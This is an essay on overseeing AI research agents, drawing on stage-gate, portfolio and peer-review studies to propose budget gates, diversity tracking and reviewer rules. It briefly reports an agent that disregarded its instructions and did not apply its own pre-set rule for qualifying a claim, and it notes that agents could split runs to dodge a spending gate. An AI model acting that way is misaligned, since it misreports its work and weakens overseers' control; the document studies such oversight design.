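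Stage gates sometimes let too many projects continue. *Stage-Gate Escalation* examines how Sony Ericsson, a former mobile phone maker, chose between projects. Early on, projects were too uncertain for anyone to disprove their business cases. Later, when better information was available, people were focused on finishing the product and less interested in updating the case. When someone did revise a case downwards, the attention this attracted seems to have made cancellation less likely. Data from a second company showed the same three patterns.

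A gate is of little use when no available evidence could count against the project, so it is better placed directly after a test that the project might have failed.

### Where formal gates have helped

Other surveys are more favourable to gates. In *How Formal Control Influences Decision‐Making Clarity and Innovation Performance*, Schultz, Salomo and colleagues (2013) surveyed 1,274 people in 162 corporate development programmes in Austria and Denmark. Programmes with formal gates performed better, and clearer decisions accounted for the whole effect. This was true even of the most radical programmes. Detailed project management, which controls the work inside a single project, stopped helping as programmes became more innovative, although the most innovative programmes did best when they combined it with gates.

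This is compatible with Sethi and Iqbal's result, because Schultz and colleagues examined the use of formal gates across a whole programme, while Sethi and Iqbal examined how strictly managers enforced criteria on single projects. A firm can be clear about who decides and when, and still let a team change its product between decisions.

The most favourable figures come from *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance* (Cooper and Edgett, 2012), a survey of 211 businesses. Each business rated its own new products from 0 to 10 on productivity, sales and profit, and Cooper and Edgett compared the best performers with the worst.

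| Practice | Best performers | Worst performers |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, defined development process | 90% | 44% |
| Written criteria for continuing or stopping | 85% | about 25% |
| Objective decisions based on facts | just over 50% | 15% |

Three quarters of the best performers also had a flexible process, twice the share among the worst. Many used shorter versions for low-risk projects, with junior staff as gatekeepers.

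The differences are large, but the percentages suggest that the two groups contained only about 20 and 27 businesses. People who say their products do well may also tend to say their meetings go well. And a profitable business can more easily afford a careful process, so the careful process may be partly a result of success rather than a cause of it. Cooper and Edgett both led companies that sell Stage-Gate.

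Their most useful finding may be that in about half of the businesses, gate meetings served as project updates and produced no decisions. These updates took as much time as decision meetings but didn't stop any projects. One medical equipment firm cut its gate paperwork from 90 pages to fewer than five and expected gatekeepers to know the project before they arrived. An agent can write 90 pages in a few minutes, so people who oversee research agents will need similar rules.

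Firms have also loosened their gates. *Modified stage-gate(r) regimes in new product development* drew on 72 engineering managers in the car industry and found that companies had made the process more efficient without significantly sacrificing novelty. *Stage Gate hybridization beyond Agile* reviews ways to combine gates with methods that repeatedly build, test and revise something. A company can use such a method inside one stage, or use it first and hand the result to the gated process. Akroyd, Narayan and Sridharan (2009), in *The use of Control Systems in New Product Development Innovation*, studied why firms choose different forms of the process for incremental and radical projects.

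Cooper himself now wants looser gates. In *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World* (2026), he and Zhao, a former ExxonMobil executive, argue that early stage-gate systems guarded mainly against false approvals because development was expensive. AI has made building and testing prototypes much cheaper, so they think false rejections now deserve more attention. They recommend that gatekeepers let a project proceed unless there is a good reason to stop it, and spend the meeting deciding which experiment to run next.

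The worked example supports the general direction of Cooper and Zhao's argument, since gates lose value as development gets cheaper. Their use of success rates is weaker. They cite the fact that only 30% of projects approved for development succeed in the market, which they call worse than tossing a coin, as a sign that people cannot judge projects well. But in the example only 21% of the approved ideas were good, and the test still turned a loss into a gain. To judge a selection process by its success rate, one also needs to know how many of the original ideas were good and how much a success earns.

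They also recognise that, under their proposal, a project may never stop because it continues by default. They therefore suggest giving gatekeepers live figures on each project's prospects, so that gatekeepers can call a review whenever the figures get worse. They found no existing dashboard that does this for product development.

Trott and colleagues doubt that another revision will help. They argue that highly uncertain projects need the freedom to change their basic concept or intended customers, which gates make difficult. They also complain that the method has changed so often that it is hard to say what would not count as stage-gate. In *Perspective*, Cooper had called it a misconception that the process is linear or rigid. He may be right about the process as he designed it, but Jetter and colleagues interviewed 17 people at 12 technology companies and found firms that officially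 required the full process for every project and then ignored it when it did not fit.

### Fixed workflows for research agents

Someone who sets up a research agent can build stages into its instructions. While developing their system, Wen and colleagues tried a fixed workflow: propose ideas, write plans, write the code, check quickly that it runs, carry out full training, analyse the results and start again. Agents that followed it did worse than agents with no workflow.

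Many ideas depend on an untested assumption. For example, an agent might want to give more weight to certain examples because it assumes their labels are more reliable. The workflow included a check that the code ran but not that the assumption was true, so agents went straight from the plan to a full training run. When agents chose their own steps, they first designed a quick, small experiment and went on to full training only if the assumption held, in effect adding a gate where it was most useful.

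Wen and colleagues present this as a preliminary result. They saw the pattern in many development runs but did not validate it at full scale, and they report no scores for the comparison.

They had a similar experience when they asked Claude to produce a large pool of specific ideas before the work started. Vague directions worked much better than these ideas, many of which sounded sensible but failed. Agents that had committed to a failing idea kept using computing power on it after the first bad signs, when they would otherwise have redirected it.

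Wen and colleagues also compared agents with evolutionary search, which keeps and varies ideas according to their scores, rather like a gate with a single strict criterion. If a run fails because training became unstable, evolutionary search may drop the whole approach. An agent can read the training log, find the cause, change a setting and try again. Like a human gatekeeper, the agent can choose Recycle where a rule based only on the score would choose Kill.

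More structure helps in some cases. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) tested agents on choosing training data for models. The agents produced only plans when they had weak scaffolding, meaning few instructions and examples, but the same underlying model produced valid rules for selecting data when the scaffolding was strong. However, the heavier the scaffolding, the less we learn about whether an agent could have found the method itself.

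Another system takes agents through a fixed process for building models that classify medical images. *Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.855 on validation data and 0.847 on the final test, so the agent had not merely tuned its model to the data it could see. The agent could not redesign the process, add a stage or go back to the literature after a surprising finding. The study did not test the parts of the process separately, and its results do not show whether the agent would have done better or worse with more freedom.

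Expertise may explain some of the difference. *Between flexibility and discipline in new product development* (2018) compared two human teams whose products won awards with two whose products failed, and concluded that teams need expertise to benefit from flexibility. One of the successful teams knew enough to redefine its product completely halfway through. Four teams are too few to establish a rule, but the same pattern would make sense for agents. An agent that cannot yet produce a valid result needs to be shown the steps, while one that can already design a good experiment mostly loses time by following them. A workflow written for an older model may therefore hold back a more capable one.

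### A checkpoint before scaling up

The weak-to-strong study is a good argument for a later gate, before a company applies an agent's idea to a full-sized model. One method reached a PGR of 0.78 in the small experiment but brought no significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4. It uses the larger model's own first guess about each example to estimate how likely the teacher's label is to be wrong, then trains on the corrected labels. On Anthropic's production systems, the best version improved the result by only 0.5 points, which could have been noise.

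Wen and colleagues traced the problem to the first guesses. On production data, the model's preference for one reply over the other was too weak to correct many labels. A team can test the strength of this preference with little compute, because collecting the guesses requires no training. A gate before scaling up could require that test and another on data the agents had never worked on.

The production result does not justify killing the method. The researchers asked the model to answer A or B immediately, and they suspect it would have guessed better if it had reasoned first. In Cooper's terms, the right decision would probably be Recycle.

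Small experiments can also lead a gatekeeper to reject ideas that would work on larger models. Wen and colleagues found that methods using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones. A company that required every idea to succeed on a small model first would never find out. It could occasionally run a large test of an idea that failed on a small model, when there is a specific reason to think that size was the problem.

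### Advice that the agent may ignore

A checkpoint can give an agent feedback without being able to stop its work. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, October 2026) describes a system in which the agent receives criticism of its research questions and decides for itself how to respond.

A person sets only a broad area, which in the reported runs was societal problems that researchers can study with public data. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol then writes at least fifteen possible questions. It checks, for example, whether the answer would follow from the definitions alone and whether public data exist to test it. It sends its five best questions to a second model, GPT-6 Astra, without revealing which it prefers. The second model returns a single critique, which costs about $2. The agent must record whether it accepts each point and why, but it may reject them all.

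Over five runs the critic made 119 points, and the agent adopted 89 of them at least in part. It never changed its choice of question, but in every run it changed what it would compare or how it would measure the result. In a study of Swiss crops, for example, it had planned to calibrate and check its estimates against the same computer-classified map, so any errors in the map would have affected both steps. After the critique it used farmers' declarations instead.

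Fujimura's rules partly explain why the choice never changed. The agent could revise its own scores, but it could not adopt or reject a question on the basis of the critic's rankings or suggestions for new topics. The agent and the critic are also both OpenAI models and may have similar blind spots. Fujimura still considered the choice of question the weakest part of the system. Two other AI models reviewed the finished papers and gave them low marks for novelty. According to 19 of their 20 reviews, a reader could have guessed part of the main answer from the study's setup. Fujimura did not run the system without the critic, so there is no way to tell how much the critic's advice improved the papers.

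The agent was just as free to ignore its own checks. In one run, the instructions asked for questions that depended on new technology, but the agent kept one that it said people could have studied before the technology existed. In another, it set a rule before the experiment for when it would have to qualify its main claim, then did not apply the rule in the summary of its first draft. A separate reviewing agent caught this.

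Advice at $2 a time is good value when an agent is designing a study, because the agent has the details and a mistake wastes only a few hours of computing. But it offers little protection when the agent might overlook a problem that matters to someone else.

### Approving resources and leaving the method open

These results suggest separating rules about how to do the work, such as the order of steps or the form of the plan, from decisions to commit money, computing power or access. Managers often combine the two in one gate. Jetter and colleagues make much the same distinction when they describe Stage-Gate as a tool for investment decisions that was never meant for monitoring daily work. Companies in their study overused it because it was often the only control they had.

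Some systems for research agents already have a person decide whether to continue just before the agent commits to the next piece of work. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory in which an agent plans experiments and runs them on an instrument. Before the agent can start a series of experiments, a person sees a panel with the objective, the samples the agent may use, the number of injections it may make and the measurement method. If the person approves, the agent carries on without asking again, and software checks each experiment against the approved limits. If the person refuses, the agent can revise the plan and resubmit it.

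The panel also fixes the measurement method, but the agent can choose each new experiment based on the last one, which a fixed workflow does not allow.

A person need not make every such decision. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a brain-scan analysis platform with a gate between planning and execution, where a researcher can approve, change or reject the plan. In a more autonomous mode, another program makes this decision using rules people set beforehand. It blocks a plan that lacks a required safeguard against related data ending up in both the training and test sets. For a debatable choice about how to process the scans, it only issues a warning, and the agent must either run the analysis both ways or mention the issue in its report.

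Such rules are harder to write for open-ended research. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026) describes a system that develops economic theory and has nine gates, which cover matters such as novelty, realism and the soundness of proofs. Nobody treats passing a gate as proof that the theory is correct. When a draft fails a gate, the system pauses, gives a reason and recommends a stage to return to. The researcher can follow the recommendation, edit the draft, end the project or, where the system allows it, override the gate and record why.

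The system also schedules six human reviews, whether or not anything has gone wrong. If each waited until the next morning, a project would lose six nights. That delay may be acceptable for a theory that an economist needs to understand anyway, but it would be hard to justify for a series of two-hour training runs.

A company could have run the weak-to-strong project with two main gates. At the first, it would approve the $18,000 budget, the data and the scoring. The agents could then use any method until the money ran out. The second gate would come before anyone tried a method on a production model, and would require results on new data and a test of the method's main assumption. The spending limit should apply to the total an agent spends on an idea, so that it can't avoid the second gate by dividing a large run into many small ones.

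The people at the second gate should also be free to approve nothing. If a company counts how many ideas pass, its researchers and agents will find ways to get more of them through, as AstraZeneca learned from its targets for drug projects.

Gates on spending also delay agents less than gates on method. An agent that needs permission for its next step can do nothing until somebody answers, but one that needs permission only to scale up an idea can test others while it waits.

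## Portfolios: spreading effort over many lines of research

A stage gate reviews one project at a time, which can make a sensible decision look like a mistake. In 1942, American officials funded all five possible ways they had of producing material for an atomic bomb, at an expected cost of about $100 million each. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recounts that centrifuges had looked like one of the two best methods the previous December, but proved unworkable, and the officials cancelled the centrifuge plant within a year. That project was a waste of money on its own, but it was reasonable as one of five bets on a problem nobody understood yet.

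A portfolio is a set of projects that a company chooses and funds together, so that a few successes pay for many failures. In the data Scherer cites, the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of the profits. Most projects in a good portfolio will therefore look disappointing, and an overseer who wants each project to justify its funding on its own will choose projects badly.

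### Trying several approaches at once

The economist Richard Nelson worked out in 1961 when a buyer should pay for several competing designs. In his example, which Scherer retells, an air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor design, which needs $100 million and 50 months to finish. The air force builds one or more prototypes at the same time and then finishes a good one if there is one.

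| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected months | Total if each month costs another $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 | $140.4 million |

The second prototype saves money as well as time. It costs $10 million, but it cuts the chance of having only poor designs from 60% to 36%, which saves an average of $12 million later. A third is worth building only if the time it saves is valuable enough.

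Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. The air force could build one prototype, scrap it if it is poor, and build the next, up to three times. This lowers the expected cost to $80.4 million but takes 65.7 months. Sequential building beats every option in the table if a month of delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

Mixing parallel and sequential trials often works better than using either alone. Scherer calculated the best number of trials when each has a 1% chance of success, costs $1,000 and takes a year, and a success brings in $25,000 a year. If all the trials run at once, the best number is 108. If they run in two rounds, with the second going ahead only if the first fails, the best plan allows for up to 174. The second round raises the chance of success from 66% to 83% and substantially increases the expected profit. Third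 and fourth rounds add little.

The nine agents in the weak-to-strong study also used this kind of mixture, running side by side while each tried one idea after another. Each agent had to wait only an hour or two for a result before choosing its next experiment. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, thought parallel work was most clearly justified when a large advance is sought, nobody knows which approach is best, and a prototype is cheap compared with the whole system. A $44 training run is very cheap compared with training a commercial model.

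### Which approach to try first

Someone who can't try everything at once has to choose an order. Weitzman (1979) solved a version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. A searcher faces several closed boxes, and opening one costs something and reveals a reward. The searcher can stop at any time and keeps only the best reward found so far.

The solution gives every box a reservation value, $z$. Suppose the searcher already has a reward worth $z$. Opening another box, with an unknown reward $x$, helps only if $x$ is greater than $z$. The reservation value is the point at which the expected improvement exactly equals the cost $c$ of opening the box:

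$$c = E\left[\max(x - z,\ 0)\right]$$

The searcher should open the box with the highest $z$ first, and stop once the best reward so far is higher than the $z$ of every box still closed. For a box that contains $R$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, the formula becomes:

$$z = R - \frac{c}{p}$$

Suppose two research ideas each cost 1 to try. One has a 5% chance of being worth 100, so its reservation value is $100 - 1/0.05 = 80$. The other has a 90% chance of being worth 60, so its reservation value is $60 - 1/0.9 = 58.9$. The riskier idea should be tried first because its reservation value is higher, even though its average profit on its own would be 4, compared with 53 for the safer idea.

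The reason is that the searcher would want to try the long shot even with 60 in hand, since a 5% chance of gaining another 40 is worth 2 and costs only 1. Only starting with the long shot can therefore save a trial, and it does so whenever the long shot succeeds. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, similarly explains that the searcher learns more about what to do next by opening the riskier box first.

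But the order makes very little difference here. The searcher can expect a profit of 54.35 with the long shot first and 54.30 with it second. The gap is similarly small in Weitzman's own example about two production technologies, at 56.3 against 55.9. Trying only the safer idea lowers the expected profit more, to 53. An overseer should probably worry less about the order and more about whether unlikely ideas get a trial at all. The order matters more when a success would let the searcher skip an expensive trial.

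The rule also depends on estimates that nobody can make very accurately. The long shot goes first only if its chance of success is above about 2.4%, and few people can tell a 5% idea from a 2% one.

Weitzman's other assumptions limit the rule too:

- The searcher opens one box at a time and can't abandon a trial halfway.
- Only the best reward counts. If several successes are useful, as when two training methods work well together, the order may change.
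- The searcher can open as many boxes as is worthwhile. With only one trial available, the safer idea is clearly the better choice.
- The searcher has to open a box before taking what is inside. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora’s box*, showed that both the order and the stopping point can change without this assumption. Taking an untested option saves the cost of the test, but the option may turn out worse than expected.
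- The boxes are independent, so one reward reveals nothing about the others.

The rule has one feature that is useful even when these assumptions fail. A box's place in the order doesn't depend on how bad its bad outcomes are, because the searcher can discard them. This holds for a training run that produces a useless model, but not for an experiment that could damage the company's systems, since the damage remains after the experiment ends. Weitzman notes that his model can include a chance that opening a box causes an accident that ends the search, which moves that box down the order.

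### What it costs when ideas are alike

The air force in Nelson's example gains from a second prototype because the second can be good when the first is poor. If both designs relied on the same faulty engine, the second would add almost nothing. Copies of one AI model are likely to share flaws in this way, since they were trained on the same data and tend to favor the same ideas.

A simple model shows how large the loss can be. Suppose the quality of each agent's idea follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two agents' ideas have correlation $\rho$. One can then split each idea's quality into a part that all the agents share and a part of its own:

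$$x_i = \mu + \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,M + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_i\right)$$

Here $M$ and the $e_i$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Picking the best idea means picking the largest $e_i$. It does nothing about $M$, which raises or lowers all the ideas together. If $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent standard normal draws, the expected quality of the best idea is:

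$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_n$$

For nine agents, $m_9$ is about 1.49.

| Correlation between agents | Expected best of nine, in standard deviations above the mean | Number of independent agents that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | between 6 and 7 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | between 4 and 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | between 2 and 3 |

Adding more agents of the same kind helps little. With a correlation of 0.8 between agents, the best of a hundred would be 1.12 standard deviations above the mean on average, while the best of five independent agents would be 1.16 above it.

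These correlations are hypothetical, and real research results are usually more skewed than a normal distribution. But agents seem to lean towards the same familiar choices. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tried four times to have a chain of six agents produce a machine learning paper without human help. Three attempts failed, and a bias towards defaults from the training data was one of six recurring problems.

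Human researchers duplicate each other's work too. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out that scientists often know about the same open problems and the same ways to solve them. Scherer likewise warns that an organisation running many parallel trials may favour certain broad approaches, which lowers the return on each additional trial. Still, people in a research department have had different teachers and careers, unlike nine copies of one model.

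Similar ideas have an advantage when researchers try them one after another, because the first result helps predict the rest. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a searcher should start with an option whose reward is highly correlated with others. So if an agent has ten variations on one method, it makes sense to test one or two before starting the others. Having ten agents each test a variation at the same time wastes most of that advantage.

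### Firms that started many projects

The best evidence on breadth in firms comes from *Resource allocation strategy for innovation portfolio management* (Klingebiel and Rammer, 2014), which uses a German survey of how many innovation projects firms had pursued and how much they sold of their new products. Firms with more projects for their size had higher sales from new products. The relationship was strongest for products new to the whole market, and stronger still among firms that stopped some projects along the way. Spending more on each project was less strongly linked to sales.

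Klingebiel and Rammer's *Resource Allocation Flexibility for Innovation Performance*, an earlier version of the study, gives more detail on the data, which cover almost 1,500 firms from 2006 to 2008. A firm counted as selective if it had discontinued any project, so one that dropped a single project out of fifty was in the same group as one that dropped half. Firms with many projects are also more likely to drop at least one. Klingebiel and Rammer therefore tried other cut-offs, such as stopping more than 20% of projects, and got the same result.

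They suggest that managers should risk spreading money too thinly rather than put too much into too few projects. Their numbers probably don't fully support this, because the analysis compares firms with the same spending per project, so a firm with more projects also spends more in total. The result is better evidence for putting extra money into new projects than for dividing a fixed budget into smaller pieces.

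Better ideas may lead a firm both to start more projects and to sell more new products, and the survey did not measure the quality of ideas. For the firms with earlier data, Klingebiel and Rammer checked whether good performance led to more projects later and found no sign that it did. This makes one kind of reverse causation less likely, but it does not account for the quality of ideas.

### Investors after experiments became cheaper

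Venture capital investors also hold portfolios, and many of their experiments became much cheaper in 2006, when Amazon began renting out computing power. A new internet company no longer had to buy its own servers before it had any customers. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) compares industries that benefited, such as software and online retail, with ones that mostly did not, such as drugs and semiconductors. It uses data on 8,961 start-ups that received their first venture funding between 2002 and 2010.

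In the industries that benefited, first investments became about 20% smaller, and investors made nearly twice as many. They also watched each company less closely: the probability that a first-round investor joined the board fell by 14%. More of the start-ups failed and fewer received a second round of funding, but those that did had gained nearly 20% more in value between the two rounds than comparable companies elsewhere.

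Ewens and colleagues explain this with a model in which an investor pays $X$ for a first test and, if it succeeds, another $Y$ to continue. After a successful test, the company has a probability $p_S$ of being worth $V$. The test is worth paying for only if its chance of success is at least:

$$p_{\min} = \frac{X}{p_S V - Y}$$

In their example, a company that passes the first test has a 40% chance of being worth $100 million but needs another $10 million of investment, so it is worth $30 million. If the first test costs $4 million, the company needs at least a 13.3% chance of passing for the test to be worth funding. If the test costs $2 million, 6.7% is enough. Cheaper tests therefore make it worthwhile to try ideas that are more likely to fail but just as valuable if they work, which fits the higher failure rate and the larger gains among the survivors.

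The total amount raised by companies that survived three years or more did not change. Cloud computing let investors postpone large payments until they knew more, but did not make mature companies cheaper to run. AI companies are in a similar position when agents can test an idea on a small model for $44 but a full-sized training run is as expensive as ever.

The comparison between industries is fairly convincing, since the two groups had followed similar trends before 2006. Ewens and colleagues also found that neither the financial crisis nor the arrival of smartphone apps could explain the results. But the study does not show that less supervision was good for the start-ups. Investors with twice as many companies had less time for each, and the founders they now funded were younger, less experienced and probably needed more help. Accelerators, new organisations that train many founders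 at once, provided some of that help.

The change also shifted investment towards ideas that a cheap early test could evaluate, and the share going to complex technologies fell. Research agents could have the same effect on an AI company. If some questions take two hours of experiments to settle and others take a month, a manager who counts results will be tempted to fund the quick ones, whether or not they matter more.

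### How agents spread out, and how they converge

In the weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues tested whether to spread agents out by comparing two teams of nine. On one team, each agent was assigned a different broad direction to start with, while agents on the other could start anywhere. The team with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher score.

To see how varied the work was, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as self-training (where a model learns from its own predictions) and data filtering. They then calculated the entropy of the mix at each moment:

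$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of agents working in family $k$. $H$ is 3.17 bits if nine agents work in nine different families, 0.92 if six work in one family and three in another, and zero if all nine work in the same one. In the team without assigned directions, the entropy soon collapsed as the agents concentrated on a few families, especially self-training. Assigning directions prevented this in the other team, even though its agents could also read each other's findings throughout.

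Each condition had only one team, so some of the difference in scores may be luck. Part of the difference in entropy also comes from the experiment's setup, because agents given nine different directions will start out in different places. They remained spread out as the work went on, which is more informative.

The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods in detail, which scored between 0.62 and 0.93, all well above the human baseline. They work in quite different ways. One looks inside the larger model for a signal of what is true, another measures how easily the model learns each example, and another checks whether similar examples have the same label. These successes were hand-picked, but someone who had funded only the direction that looked most promising would have missed most of them.

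More detailed instructions did not bring more variety. In the preliminary runs, the specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance leaned heavily towards a few approaches, again including self-training. This helps explain why those ideas did worse than vague directions. Sampling more ideas and having models check and debate them helped somewhat but did not solve the problem, so a long list of ideas from one model can still be mostly variations on a few.

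### Agents that tuned and did not redesign

Assigning areas does not always produce new kinds of ideas. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi, 2026) gave agents a problem from Nokia Bell Labs. When a fault occurs in a telephone network, engineers file a ticket, and a search system must find the document that explains the fix. The agents tried to increase the share of tickets for which the system's first result was correct.

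| System | First result correct |
|---|---|
| One model trained by people | 20.0% |
| Several such models combined by people | 25.1% |
| Best system found by an agent | 34.3% |
| Best system built by people | 38.0% |

The agent's system was a single model with well-chosen settings and training data. The best human system also combined several models, generated extra training examples and reordered the search results in a second step. No agent tried any of these three techniques. The instructions described them in three of the eight reported campaigns, but the agents kept adjusting single models.

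The agents also made these adjustments without much thought. An agent would train for two rounds instead of one without checking whether the model was still improving, or raise the maximum document length from 256 to 384 units of text without checking how long the documents were.

Min and colleagues tried to widen the search. In some campaigns they divided the agents into three teams, one each for document representation, training data creation, and the model and its settings. The teams explored more widely, but their discussions rarely produced useful proposals other than more tuning. The best of these campaigns ran 132 experiments and got 26.5% of first results right, while the best single agent reached 34.3% after 17 experiments. This is not a fair test of teams, because they started with a smaller model than the single agents did, but it does show that a search can be rather narrow even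 with many experiments.

The agents' rule for accepting changes may have made this worse. The single-agent campaigns extended a program that keeps a change if it improves the score and otherwise goes back to the previous version. This rule tends to reject new designs, because they often score worse than a well-tuned old one until someone has tuned them too. Manso's model predicts the same problem for researchers whose early failures count against them.

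In single-agent campaigns, Min and colleagues also gave the agents a list of choices about documents and training data. The agents then explored more than the usual settings, but they mostly switched between the listed options and wrote little new code. The researchers deliberately did not assign any agent to try combining models, because they wanted to see whether agents would discover this themselves. An overseer who only wants a better search system could give one agent that job.

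The study covers one task and a few campaigns, which differed from each other in several ways. Min and colleagues expect that more capable agents might need less direction. But comparison with the weak-to-strong study suggests that the content of a direction matters. An agent told to "work on the training data" can still just adjust numbers in the existing design, while one told to "find a way to use what the larger model already knows" needs a different method from the start.

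### Steering the set and leaving the experiments alone

A person needs very little time to influence which lines of research the agents pursue. The agents in the weak-to-strong study worked for 800 hours, enough for about 400 two-hour training runs. At half an hour per run, a researcher would need 200 hours to approve them all, whereas writing nine broad directions might take an afternoon.

Choosing these directions is the intervention with the best evidence. The directions should call for different methods and include a few that the overseer doubts, because the agents often proved Wen and colleagues wrong. Wen and colleagues wonder whether this kind of research needs good taste at all or just enough diversity. Diversity may well be enough when a trial costs $44 and a server scores it, but it can't be enough for month-long training runs, because a company can afford only a few and has to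 choose.

The overseer can also divide the budget in advance. In a project like this one, splitting $18,000 equally among nine lines would give each $2,000. If a share is set aside for work that is slow or unlikely to succeed, that work doesn't have to compete every day with experiments that give quick results. The overseer has to judge how large the share should be, as neither the firm studies nor the agent studies offer a figure.

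While the agents work, a program can track how varied their ideas are, so the overseer doesn't have to read every experiment. It can sort the ideas into families and calculate the entropy, as Wen and colleagues did, and alert the overseer when most agents have moved into the same family. The agents may have found the best approach. If they haven't, the overseer can give two or three of them a new direction or replace them with agents that run on another company's model. Different models would probably have more varied ideas, but neither study tested a mixed team.

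Finally, someone has to decide which lines to stop. German firms gained more from breadth when they also dropped projects, and venture investors abandoned most of their new start-ups after the first funding round. For agents, the overseer could let each line complete a minimum number of runs without interference, then move money from the weakest lines to the strongest. The minimum should be high enough for an agent to fix a badly chosen setting and try again, and higher still for a line that needs a new design before it can show any improvement.

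## Review: how well people and models judge research

Whoever decides which lines of research to stop has to judge the work of other people or agents. A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistakes or add new ones, depending on how a manager combines their verdicts.

### Two ways to combine reviewers

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares hierarchies, organisations in which a project needs everyone's approval, with polyarchies, in which one person's approval is enough.

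Suppose two reviewers each approve 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, 49% of good projects (0.7 × 0.7) and 9% of bad ones pass. If one approval is enough, a project fails only when both reviewers reject it, so 91% of good projects and 51% of bad ones pass.

The better rule depends on what is at stake. The next table gives the total gain from 100 projects, half of them good.

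| Stakes | One reviewer | Both must approve | Either can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good project earns 1, bad one loses 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Good project earns 1, bad one loses 3 | −10 | 11 | −31 |
| Good project earns 3, bad one loses 1 | 90 | 69 | 111 |

With equal stakes, the second reviewer adds nothing under either rule. More generally, let $g$ be the share of projects that are good, $G$ the gain from a good one, $L$ the loss from a bad one, and $p$ and $q$ the shares of good and bad projects that a reviewer passes. Requiring a second approval is worthwhile, before counting the reviewer's time, when:

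$$(1-g)\,L\,q(1-q) > g\,G\,p(1-p)$$

The left side is the loss from bad projects that the first reviewer passes and the second stops. The right side is the gain the company misses when the second reviewer stops good projects that the first passed. The company misses much less of this gain if reviewers rarely reject good work. If they passed 95% of good projects and still passed 30% of bad ones, a second approval would be worthwhile unless the good projects had more than four times as much at stake as the bad ones.

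An agent's idea for a $44 training run should need at most one reviewer's approval, while requiring two approvals makes more sense for a change to a production model.

All this assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If their verdicts on projects of the same quality have correlation $\rho$, the share that both approve is:

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With a correlation of 0.8 between their decisions, two reviewers who must both approve a project pass 66% of good projects and 26% of bad ones. One reviewer alone passes 70% and 30%, so adding the second makes little difference.

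An argument that wrongly convinces one copy of a model will probably convince another copy too. Running the model twice still removes some random variation, and a second copy can help if it has different information or a narrower job, such as checking whether a reported number appears in the log. But a manager who sees two approvals from the same model shouldn't count them as two opinions without checking how often the copies disagree on work of known quality.

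### What human reviewers achieve

People also make correlated mistakes, and their verdicts on research are less reliable than the formality of the process suggests.

Some of the best evidence in reviewers' favour comes from *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015), which examined more than 130,000 NIH grants. Among funded grants, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. These gaps remained after Li and Agha adjusted for the scientists' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so the reviewers apparently saw something in the proposals that past achievements didn't show.

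Reviewers did less well at separating strong proposals from each other. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the data for only the grants with scores in the top fifth, and found that these scores distinguished poorly between more and less productive projects. This is the range that matters when a funder can afford only one proposal in ten.

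NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, tested its own reviewers by sending some papers to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would disagree on 37.5% of them, so the real committees were only about a third of the way from random choice to perfect agreement.

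Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, later checked the papers' citations in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Reviewers' scores predicted citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. They concluded that the process identified poor papers well but did not identify good ones well. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but this result and the reanalysis of the grants both suggest that reviewers are more useful for removing weak work than for choosing the best of what remains.

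Review may also screen out unusual work. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment at a medical school in which 142 researchers were randomly assigned to score 150 grant proposals, about 15 each. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Because assignment was random, the lower scores for novel proposals can't be explained by those proposals going to harsher reviewers. But the experiment didn't measure later results, so the novel proposals may have deserved somewhat lower scores.

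*Evaluating Novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) found a similar problem in the panels that chose research projects at a large professional services firm. Projects with some novelty received a larger share of the money they asked for, but very novel ones received a smaller share. Panels were less favourable to novelty when their workload was heavy and more favourable when their members had more varied expertise. A company whose agents start producing many more proposals should expect its reviewers to become more conservative.

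### Asking models to choose between proposals

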